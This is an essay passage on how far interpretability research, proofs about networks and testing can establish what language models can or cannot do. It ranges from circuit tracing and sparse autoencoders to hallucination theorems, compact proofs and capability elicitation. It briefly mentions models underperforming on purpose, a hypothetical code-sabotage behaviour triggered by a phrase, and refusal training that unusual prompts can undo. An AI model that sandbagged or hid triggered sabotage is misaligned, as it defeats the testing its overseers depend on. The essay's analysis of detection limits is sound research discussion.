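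In one test, researchers asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended with "rabbit". Although Claude produces one word at a time, the researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it began the second line. The planned word also influenced the words before it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line that ended with "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended with "green".

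Anthropic also studied how Claude adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the sum, while another works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When a user asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from text people wrote, and had learned to do the sum in a different way. A model's own account of its method is therefore weak evidence about the method.

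Claude 3.5 Haiku used many of the same features for the same idea in different languages, and Anthropic found that the shared proportion was more than twice as large as in a smaller model. In this one respect, greater size helped researchers, because they have less to explain if one mechanism does a job in English, French and Chinese than if each language has its own.

Even so, Anthropic's map was far from complete. Its researchers said their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The diagrams also describe the stand-in, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained its own stand-in to study how a language model handles a task about which number is greater. The best version had a token accuracy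 of 59%, which Goodfire says is consistent with Anthropic's results. The diagram may not show whatever produces the rest of a model's predictions.

### Disappointment and two programmes

Anthropic's stand-in was related to the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's internal values as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* says researchers were excited when they first used the approach on a deliberately simple network with 512 neurons and found a feature for "God". By 2024–2025, it says, the clarity had gone and everyone was "back to feeling confused and miserable".

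In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, but a simple linear classifier trained on the model's raw internal values did better, particularly on kinds of requests that weren't in the training examples. Anthropic published its results on Claude the same month, in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. A reader of the forum copy remarked that Anthropic was endorsing sparse autoencoders just after DeepMind had rejected them. The reader was impressed by the addition example but thought researchers might still only be able to say that one cluster of features roughly matches one type of thing.

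The two results don't contradict each other, because DeepMind asked whether the features were the best tool for a particular job, while Anthropic asked whether they could reveal anything about how a model reaches its answers. Features that are poor at detection might still help researchers study a model. But DeepMind's comparison is a good reason to distrust explanations that merely sound right, since the features had sensible labels and still performed worse than a method that offered no explanation.

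Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, also led the DeepMind team. Later in 2025 he and his colleagues argued for "pragmatic" interpretability, which means picking a practical problem, trying simple methods first and judging an idea by whether it helps. Supporters of "ambitious" interpretability still want to understand networks completely. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao tried to make that easier by forcing nearly all of a network's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections.

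They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could do a given task. In Python code, for example, a piece of quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with. The circuit that handles this has only a few steps. It detects the opening quotation mark, records which kind it is, and copies that kind to the place where the text should end. The circuit still did the task after the researchers removed the rest of the network, which failed without it.

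This account is more complete than the one Anthropic could give of Claude, but it describes a much weaker model. Gao and colleagues found that making a network's weights sparser made it easier to understand but less capable. Larger networks improved the trade-off, but the researchers couldn't yet keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. By comparison, Large 4 uses 52 billion parameters for every token.

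ARC has a different complaint, that the ambitious side has spent too much effort on partly understanding very complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks in ARC's collection, so ARC considers fully explaining the tiny networks that do them practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model. I find this persuasive about full explanations, but it isn't an objection to the pragmatic programme, which doesn't need them.

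### Can such networks never be explained?

Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, thinks both programmes are wasting their time. In *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, published in Communications of the ACM, he writes of models that consist only of neural networks, "There can be no explainability in such models", and compares people who disagree to those who think the Earth is flat. He argues that explaining an output requires working backwards through the computation and accounting for every step in terms of the original inputs. Ordinary programs allow this because they keep a structured record, such as a computation graph, in which each part has a meaning. Neural networks, he says, have no such structure, so nobody can explain them.

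The ten-parameter network is a counterexample to Saba's claim. It learned from examples and contains no symbols, yet ARC can explain every answer it gives in terms of x and y. The modular-addition network is a larger counterexample. Most explanations come from the people studying a system and aren't recorded in the system itself, as when hydrologists explain why a river floods. So both networks can still count as explained even if, as Saba could object, the researchers supplied the meaning.

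Neural networks also have computation graphs, and the standard training method works by going backwards through them. People don't know what most of the intermediate numbers mean, but Saba's argument doesn't show that they can't find out.

He could more easily defend a claim about what human minds can understand. ARC itself thinks that most networks will contain structures "far too complex to allow for a full human understanding". It is looking for explanations that a computer can use, which might be as long as the network and just as unreadable. Someone could give such an explanation to a program and learn how often Large 4 would do something dangerous without understanding why. Whether this counts as explaining the network depends partly on what "explaining" means, but it would be enough to support a claim about what the network does.

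Attempts to explain large networks may not succeed. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director writes that GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, can be explained in principle but is for now "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". Anyone can measure how many random mathematics problems it solves, but nobody can predict the result from its weights. He thinks it is very likely that every regularity like this success rate has a good explanation. He sees a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers. These are one person's guesses, but they express doubt more sensibly than the claim that "there can be no explainability".

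### What a mechanism can prove

A model's output is enough to show that it can write a rhyming couplet, but interpretability helps test claims about how it does so. For example, some people have said that language models can't plan ahead because they produce one token at a time. A finished couplet doesn't refute this, since a model might reach the end of the line and find a rhyme by luck. The experiment on the "rabbit" feature does, at least for plans a few words long, because changing the feature changed the words that led up to the rhyme. One well-tested example is enough to refute the claim, even though Anthropic could explain only a quarter of its prompts.

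Similarly, the modular-addition network disproves the claim that neural networks can store examples but cannot learn a rule, though it does not show how Large 4 adds.

Showing that a mechanism is absent is much harder. Researchers who find no circuit for sabotaging code may have missed one, because it could be in the part of the model that their tools don't reproduce or active only on prompts they didn't try. Running the model on random inputs may not help. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle published by the trading firm Jane Street, a network that outputs 0 for almost all inputs. The firm designed it so that people couldn't find the answer by trying inputs and had to study the weights.

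Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Large 4 contains such a circuit, and examines it with tools that would find the circuit a quarter of the time if it were there. If they find nothing, the probability should fall to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%

If the tools would find it 99% of the time, the probability would fall to about 1%. So how much an empty search lowers the probability depends almost entirely on how complete the search was, and nobody knows how to measure that well for large models. The search of the ten-parameter network covered everything, so ARC can say that the network never confuses 1.1 with 1.

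## What can be proved about what a model cannot do

Nobody can search Large 4 as thoroughly as ARC searched its ten-parameter network. But some claims about what a model can't do can be proved without a search, because they hold for every possible setting of the parameters. The proofs make quite different assumptions.

### Counting bits

The counting argument that limits how many random digits a model can recite also applies to ordinary text. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 16 trillion bits. Suppose it has to recite all of its training data word for word, and the data consists of 15 trillion tokens of varied text. At about four characters per token and one bit of information per character, that is 60 trillion bits. There are about 2^(6 × 10^13) possible texts of this kind, but only 2^(1.6 × 10^13) settings of the parameters, so almost none of the texts has a setting that reproduces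 it, whatever the training method.

The uncertain number in this argument is one bit of information per character. A simple text file uses eight bits per character, but English needs fewer because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before them. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used people's guesses of the next letter in a text to estimate that English carries roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law gives a similar figure. Its irreducible loss of 1.69 nats per token equals 2.4 bits per token, or about 4.6 terabytes for 15 trillion tokens. The argument fails only if the true figure is below about 0.27 bits per character.

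Duplicated text could bring it that low. A second copy of a page adds almost no information, since a model that has stored the first only needs to store where to repeat it. Two terabytes can hold 4 trillion tokens of varied text, so the model might have room for everything if fewer than that remained without the repeats. The bound also doesn't rule out memorizing any particular passage. A model that can't store all of its training data may still be able to recite a famous speech that appears in it thousands of times.

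Trained models seem to store much less than the bound allows. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits and there is no rule to learn, so a model can predict the sequences better than chance only by memorising them. With more data, the amount a model memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

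At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters would hold 0.45 terabytes, or 6% of the 7.5 terabytes needed. This estimate is much less secure than the 2-terabyte bound, which does not depend on measurements of this kind. The models in these tests had at most 20 million parameters, and Morris and colleagues point out that they measured only a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best way to store the data. The result also depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in a similar experiment with random labels.

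Reciting a passage doesn't prove that a model has stored it. A model that can do arithmetic may produce the digits of 2^100 without ever having seen them. Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated real text and gave them the first 32 tokens of passages to complete. When the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it hardly more often than passages they had never seen.

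### What one pass can compute

Most tasks need little storage, so we can't learn much about them by counting bits. Expressivity results cover some of these tasks. They are theorems about which functions an architecture can compute with some setting of its weights.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example using the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from only the two words before it. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so the model gives "her" the same probability q after each. It is wrong with probability at least 1 − q in the first case and at least q in the second, so its average error rate over the two is at least one half, however it is trained.

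A transformer's limits are harder to find because its attention can reach every earlier token in the passage. Many of the theorems concern parity, the task of saying whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. For two-digit strings, this is the task that no single logistic unit can do. Parity is hard because changing any one digit reverses the answer, however long the string is.

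Michael Hahn (2020) used this fact in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. Attention takes averages, and changing one number in an average of n numbers changes the average by an amount proportional to 1/n. Hahn showed that, under certain conditions, the same is true of the output of a transformer of fixed size, so changing one digit in a string of a hundred thousand hardly affects the output. The transformer therefore can't predict the parity of very long strings with high confidence. He also proved that if each attention head uses only the position with the highest score, instead of an average, the transformer can't recognise parity at all once the strings are long enough.

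Two years later, in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, David Chiang and Peter Cholak (2022) built a transformer that computes parity for strings of any length. Its first layer averages the digits to get the proportion of ones. The network then compares each position's number with the number of ones. If there are five ones, only position 5 matches, and the second layer checks whether the matching position is odd or even.

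This doesn't contradict Hahn's theorem about averages, because the theorem limits how confident the network can be, not whether its preferred answer is right. On a long string, Chiang and Cholak's first version might give the right answer a probability of 50.001%. Software that always chose the likelier answer would get every string right, but picking answers at random according to their probabilities would do little better than a coin toss. Chiang and Cholak then added layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the numbers inside a transformer and that Hahn's conditions had excluded. They showed that the network could then be as confident as they liked. So the limit depended on a detail that someone summarising the theorem as "transformers can't do parity" would probably leave out.

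William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a more general limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). A transformer has a fixed number of layers (61 in Kimi K2) however long the prompt is. A longer prompt gives each layer more work to do in parallel, but it doesn't add steps that can build on earlier ones. They showed that one pass of a transformer whose numbers have limited precision can therefore solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of layers, using simple logic gates and majority-vote gates, if the number of gates doesn't grow too quickly with input length.

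Parity is in TC0, but following five cups on a table through a long series of swaps probably isn't. Each swap is trivial, but its effect depends on where the earlier swaps left the cups. Most experts believe that no circuit with a fixed number of layers can follow the cups however many swaps there are, but nobody has proved it. The claim that a transformer can't do this in one pass therefore depends on a very plausible conjecture.

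Even if the conjecture is true, it implies little about a model of ordinary size. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and 17 for 131,072, a number of swaps that many models can't read at once. A 61-layer network could easily have enough layers for that. By the theorem, any fixed number of layers is too few once the prompt is long enough, but for a real model this may happen only with prompts far too long to fit. The theorem doesn't address whether training would find the method of pairs.

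### With a scratchpad

Language models can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, instead of answering in one pass. A model that writes down the positions of the cups after every swap only has to work out one swap at a time, because it can read the latest positions back from its own text.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much writing intermediate steps helps. If the number of steps can grow in proportion to the length of the input, a slightly idealised transformer can follow the cups through any number of swaps. If the number can grow as a fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube, the transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These include sorting a list, finding the shortest route on a map, and most of what people use computers for.

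Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to write out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and gets 1. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as separate letters. No theorem implies that it must fail, since counting the letters in a short word is well within what one pass can compute. But someone who had tested only DeepSeek-V3 might have concluded that language models can't count letters.

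*Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu et al., 2025) went further and proved that a single transformer of fixed size can compute anything a computer can, if it receives the right prompt and can write as many steps as it needs. The prompt acts as the program. Computer scientists call such a system Turing complete. So the claim "no transformer can ever compute X" is false for every X that a computer can compute, if the transformer can write unlimited intermediate steps.

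Like the theorem about networks run in a loop, this result doesn't show what Large 4 can do. Qiu and colleagues chose their transformer's weights for the proof, and Large 4 has a limited context, so it can't write forever. A laptop is also Turing complete, apart from its limited memory, but it can't do someone's accounts without the right software.

Theorems about a single pass don't apply to the same network with a scratchpad, let alone to one that can use a calculator or write and run programs, though people often quote them as if they did. Before relying on such a theorem, it is worth checking which system it describes, whether it holds only for extremely long inputs, and whether it limits the model's accuracy or only its confidence in the right answer.

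A few limits hold no matter how many steps a model takes or which tools it uses. A one-time pad encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. Every message of that length is equally consistent with the encrypted text, so a reader who has only the encrypted text learns nothing about the message except its length. This is true of Large 4, of a model a million times larger, and of every human codebreaker. The encryption that protects ordinary websites is less certain because its security depends on some mathematical problems being hard, which nobody has proved.

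Turing completeness also does not establish the agnostics' view that nobody can say what a language model will never do. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This theorem applies to Turing-complete systems, but it only rules out a method that works in every case. It is often easy to prove that a particular program stops, and the proof is trivial for a language model whose software ends every answer after 100,000 tokens.

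### Is hallucination inevitable?

The best-known impossibility claim about language models concerns hallucination, the tendency to state plausible falsehoods. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim to prove that no combination of architecture, training data and prompt can eliminate it. The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor developed in the nineteenth century.

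If all possible models are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and all possible questions are numbered the same way, we can define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of every model with the same or a lower number, so model 7 is wrong on question 7 and every question after it.

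The proof is valid, but it isn't specific to neural networks. It works for any list of computer programs that always give an answer, including expert systems and chess programs, because it doesn't depend on how they produce their answers. It also defines the correct answers by a rule designed to contradict the models, and there is no reason to think that the facts of chemistry or tax law follow such a rule. Xu and colleagues reply that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. That argument shows at most that there are some questions a given model will get wrong.

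How often people ask those questions also matters. The title of a later paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), summarizes this objection well. A calculator gives wrong answers to the infinitely many sums that have too many digits for its display, but people don't call calculators unreliable for that reason.

Xu and colleagues make more useful claims about particular tasks. For example, a model can't list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet in time that grows only as a fixed power of n, because there are 2^n strings to write, or about 1.1 trillion when n is 40. The proof doesn't rely on contradicting models, and no training can get around this limit.

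Kalai and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about hallucination in general. They describe a simple system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers the questions in the database, does well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and otherwise says "I don't know". If the database contains no mistakes, the system never hallucinates. Kalai and two of his three colleagues work at OpenAI, which presumably wants the problem to be solvable, but anyone can check the example.

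The disagreement is mostly about whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues formally define a hallucination as any answer that differs from the correct one, so "I don't know" would normally count. Later, however, they say that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also accept that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that get facts from outside sources, such as a search engine. They have proved that no program can answer every question correctly, which is much less surprising than the claim in their title.

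Kalai and colleagues think that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Their argument starts with arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. A method that goes back to Turing uses the share of observations that are of things seen only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of something new. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of questions about birthdays should concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and it will usually guess wrong about them.

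The theorem is more careful. With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear once, m is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. With s = 20% and a million examples, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8%, even if δ is zero. With a billion examples it is 19%.

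Ordinary training on text pushes the term δ towards zero, because if a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss, training will tend to make that change. But developers can train the model further to say "I don't know" more often than people do in the original text. This makes δ larger, so the theorem no longer requires errors.

Kalai and colleagues think that models keep guessing partly because of how people mark them. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a stranger's birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is better than nothing. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then scores, on average,

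p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

The database system shows that hallucinations are avoidable, but hardly anyone would want to use it. Kalai and colleagues cite other theorems showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. So it is safe to claim categorically that a language model must sometimes either make a mistake or decline to answer, but it doesn't follow that language models will always make things up.

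### Proofs about one trained network

The theorems discussed so far hold for every setting of the weights, so they don't depend on what a particular model has learned. Other proofs start from the weights of one trained network and establish how often it is right.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved how accurate 151 small transformers are at finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This brute-force proof shows that the networks are right on 99.92% of inputs on average, and takes about 140 trillion operations per network.

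Checking every possible input is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of just twenty tokens. Gross and colleagues therefore asked whether understanding a network makes it possible to prove something about it with less work.

They found that the networks use a simple procedure. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by 1, then copies the numbers it attends to. If the input contains 40 and 30, 40 gets over 200,000 times as much weight as 30, so the output is almost exactly a copy of 40.

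The first shortcut uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 10, 25, 40, 30. Gross and colleagues proved that if such a network is right on all the simpler inputs made from 40 (the largest number), 30 (the last number) and at most one of the others, it must also be right on the full input. So they only had to check combinations of three numbers, and they could assume the worst order instead of trying every order. The resulting proof takes about 34 million operations, about four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

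Shorter proofs use more of what the researchers learned about the procedure. One kind takes only about 2 million operations but guarantees just 70% accuracy. Some others guarantee almost nothing. Researchers call a bound like "at least 0.0003% accurate" vacuous, because it is true but useless. These bounds were weak because the proofs discarded details they needed, while the networks' actual accuracy stayed the same.

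If a network gets a thousand random test inputs right, there is still a small chance that the result was luck. The 95.3% bound holds for certain over all the inputs. But it leaves up to 4.7% of them, nearly 800,000, on which the network could do anything without contradicting the proof. Someone worried that a model sabotages code when it sees a certain phrase would need a bound extremely close to 100%, or a separate proof about that phrase.

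### Why the proofs stay small

The main obstacle is that small errors add up. A description of a network's procedure is usually only approximately right, and a proof that doesn't account for how the errors combine has to assume the worst case. In one of their shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues simplified several tables of weights that the network multiplies together. The actual error in the product was small, but the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger, which made the bound useless.

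More layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how the possible error grows:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 in each of 61 layers, an error at the start could grow by a factor of about 2 × 10^18. Even with K = 1.1, it could grow by a factor of more than 300. In a real network, many of these errors probably cancel or fade, as the random motions of molecules do in a litre of air. But a proof can't assume that they cancel without showing why.

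ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs about large networks are unworkable because it is often very hard to prove that something has no hidden pattern. For example, nearly everyone believes that each digit appears equally often in π in the long run, but nobody has proved it. ARC therefore looks for mechanistic estimates, which allow it to assume that there is no further pattern until someone finds one. Unlike a proof, such an estimate may turn out to be wrong.

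Researchers have extended compact proofs, though not to anything like Large 4. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. The 120 possible rearrangements make 14,400 pairs. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful accuracy bound from either of two earlier explanations of how such networks work, and found that both had missed part of the structure. Their own explanation led to a proof that runs three times faster than checking every pair and guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The bound was lower for the others, even though they had the same design and task.

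That is a modest saving for a lot of work, and people had to write the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* works out a general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a tool, related to the sparse autoencoder, that describes several layers of a network with one shared list of features. Researchers could use the procedure on any network for which they could train a crosscoder, instead of writing each proof by hand. The paper tests parts of it on a small model that writes children's stories and has 33 million parameters. Large 4 has about 32,000 times as many. The procedure gives meaningful bounds within a single layer of a certain kind, but the bound for the whole small model is vacuous.

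Other researchers make the problem easier by proving less about each network. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from one input and prove statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most weight, that hold for all sufficiently similar inputs. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies a pre-trained transformer one block at a time, for a given set of prompts. These guarantees don't cover a prompt that nobody has thought of. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both compact proofs and a related method that finds circuits with guarantees still work only on small models because they are hard to scale up.

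Even with faster methods, a proof would need an exact definition of success. Such a definition exists for finding the largest of four numbers. Repairing a faulty program has one only if someone can state precisely what the program should do, and passing a set of tests isn't the same as meeting that specification. Nobody has a definition of "never helps anyone build a weapon" that a computer could check, so nobody can yet write down the theorem to be proved.

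## What passing or failing a test shows about a capability

People can't prove most of what they want to know about Large 4, so they test it. For example, they give the model a faulty program and see whether it repairs it. A pass and a fail usually aren't equally strong evidence about whether the model has the capability.

In *On the reliability of programs*, written long before language models, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His example was the circuit that multiplied 27-bit numbers in his university's computer. There are 2^54 possible pairs of such numbers, so at 2^14 multiplications per second, trying each pair once would take about 30,000 years. Dijkstra thought the only alternative was to study the inner structure until one could argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too.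 He wanted programmers to write programs simple enough for this, but a neural network's procedure comes from training, so no programmer can write it that way.

Dijkstra's remark has exceptions. The article *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing a function on every possible input can prove it correct if the set of inputs is finite. Gross and colleagues' brute-force check of 16.8 million inputs was a proof of this kind.

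In July 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) adapted the remark for people using GPT-3: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In the vast majority of cases where GPT-3 failed at first, Gwern had eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

Dijkstra's argument from failures and Gwern's from successes both rely on the fact that one counterexample refutes a universal claim. One bug refutes "this program is correct", and one genuine success refutes "this model can't do X". One failure also refutes "this model always does X", however many successes came before.

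A model can fail a task for many reasons even when it is able to do it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) mentions unstable output, ambiguous wording and software that misreads the answer, and calls a single failed item an observation rather than a diagnosis. A model may also underperform on purpose. Careful testers therefore use elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance with prompts, tools, further training or repeated tries. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin give examples of improvements that required no change to the model's parameters. Models often do better when the prompt includes worked examples or asks for intermediate steps, and on one set of abstract puzzles, changing only how software split the text into tokens improved the results significantly.

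### What 300 failures show

Suppose someone tries Large 4 on a certain kind of task 300 times and it fails every time. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

(1 − p)^300

If a model's true success rate on a task were 1%, the chance of it failing 300 independent attempts in a row would be 4.9%. A higher success rate would make that even less likely, so after 300 failures and no successes, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n.

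Even a model with a 1% success rate would succeed about ten times in 1,000 tries. If the rate is 0.1%, there is a 74% chance of seeing no successes in 300 tries, but a million tries would produce about a thousand.

How much these rare successes matter depends on whether anyone can recognise them. A programmer with good automated tests can run the model 300 times and keep the one repair that passes. Someone who asks for a diagnosis and gets 300 different answers is no better off if one of them is right but they can't tell which.

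The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent, and they may not be. At a setting called temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time, and three hundred tries count as only one. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, GPT-3 could give the same wrong answer forever at temperature zero, even if sampling several answers and ranking them would produce the right one almost every time.

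Repeated failures put an upper limit on a model's success rate, but only for the kind of prompt tested. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" ten times out of ten, which puts its success rate on that prompt below about 26%. A thousand more failures would have lowered the limit to 0.3%, but they wouldn't have shown how the model does when told to spell the word out first.

### Failures too rare to find

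The same arithmetic applies to a run of successes. If Large 4 repairs 300 programs without a mistake, its failure rate on programs like those is probably below 1%. That rate may be low enough for a programmer who checks every repair, but not for software that flies an aircraft.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a flight-control program that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a program runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails, so a tester with one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

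Some engineers hoped to save time by measuring how quickly a program improves as they remove its bugs, then extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a real program, whose chance of failing on any given input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six rounds of repairs. If the trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

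Testing is feasible when a system gets few inputs and engineers can test it much faster than it normally runs. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough. Butler and Finelli didn't think this helped with flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Others are slightly more hopeful about software in general. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, says that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest".

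Language models are well suited to repeated testing because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. About three million runs without a failure would put the failure rate below one in a million. But a person or program has to judge all three million answers correctly, and the prompts have to resemble the ones people will use. Even then, a model that handles a hundred million daily requests could fail a hundred times a day.

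### When does a model have a capability?

One success may not show that a model can do a task, because it could be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores the prompt and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof of a hard theorem, but it would be odd to say that UNIFORM can prove theorems.

How much luck matters depends on the task. If the only right answer is ten tokens long and there are 100,000 tokens to choose from, UNIFORM gets it right once in 10^50 tries. On a yes-or-no question with the answer restricted to those two words, it would be right half the time. So one correct proof is strong evidence of a capability, while one correct "yes" is almost none. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability of success, and separates tasks a model solves reliably from those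 where a correct answer is practically impossible or may be a lucky guess. Researchers have to choose what success rate counts as reliable. Harding and Sharadin note that for a harmful ability such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if there is any situation in which the model does it.

They propose that a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". The conditions include the prompt, the way software picks tokens and anything else around the network. A model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. This doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

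One way to check whether a correct answer is evidence of a capability is to vary the task and the wording separately. The model's answer should change when the task changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. If 23 becomes 24, the correct answer is 58, but the model still answers 57, so its first answer was no evidence that it can add.

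Harding and Sharadin also use the example of Kevin, who is supposed to be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He could have this ability and still fail in a badly lit room. He could also get every vase right without the ability, either because he had memorised these particular vases or because the forgeries happened to be in worse condition. A tester could check for these explanations by showing him new vases, including some forgeries in good condition.

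This account handles refusals well. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries, rather than how well it does when it tries. That would explain why an unusual prompt or a little extra training can bring the behaviour back. A tester who follows their method counts only the attempts.

A model's defenders could dismiss every failure as a case of not trying. Harding and Sharadin partly answer this worry by asking testers to fix their test for trying in advance, and to be wary when it leaves only a few attempts. The phrase "some set of conditions" creates a problem that is harder to avoid. Their procedure concludes that a model lacks an ability if no set of conditions works, but a tester can try only a few of the endless possible prompts, so "Large 4 can't do X" is nearly always unproven by this definition. A tester can establish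 the smaller claim that "Large 4 failed 300 times with this prompt and no tools."

Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do in general from what it can do where people use it. If a filter blocked every harmful answer, the product would lack the harmful ability, but the model inside would still have it. For a model that people can reach only through a company's website, what it can do on that website may be what matters. Anyone can download Large 4 and run it without a filter, so its general ability matters more.

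### Successes that mislead

A model may pass a test because the answers were in its training data. Harding and Sharadin cite research which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised the Tübingen cause–effect pairs, a standard data set for testing reasoning about causes. An older model, BERT, did well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using crude rules such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples in which those rules gave the wrong answer.

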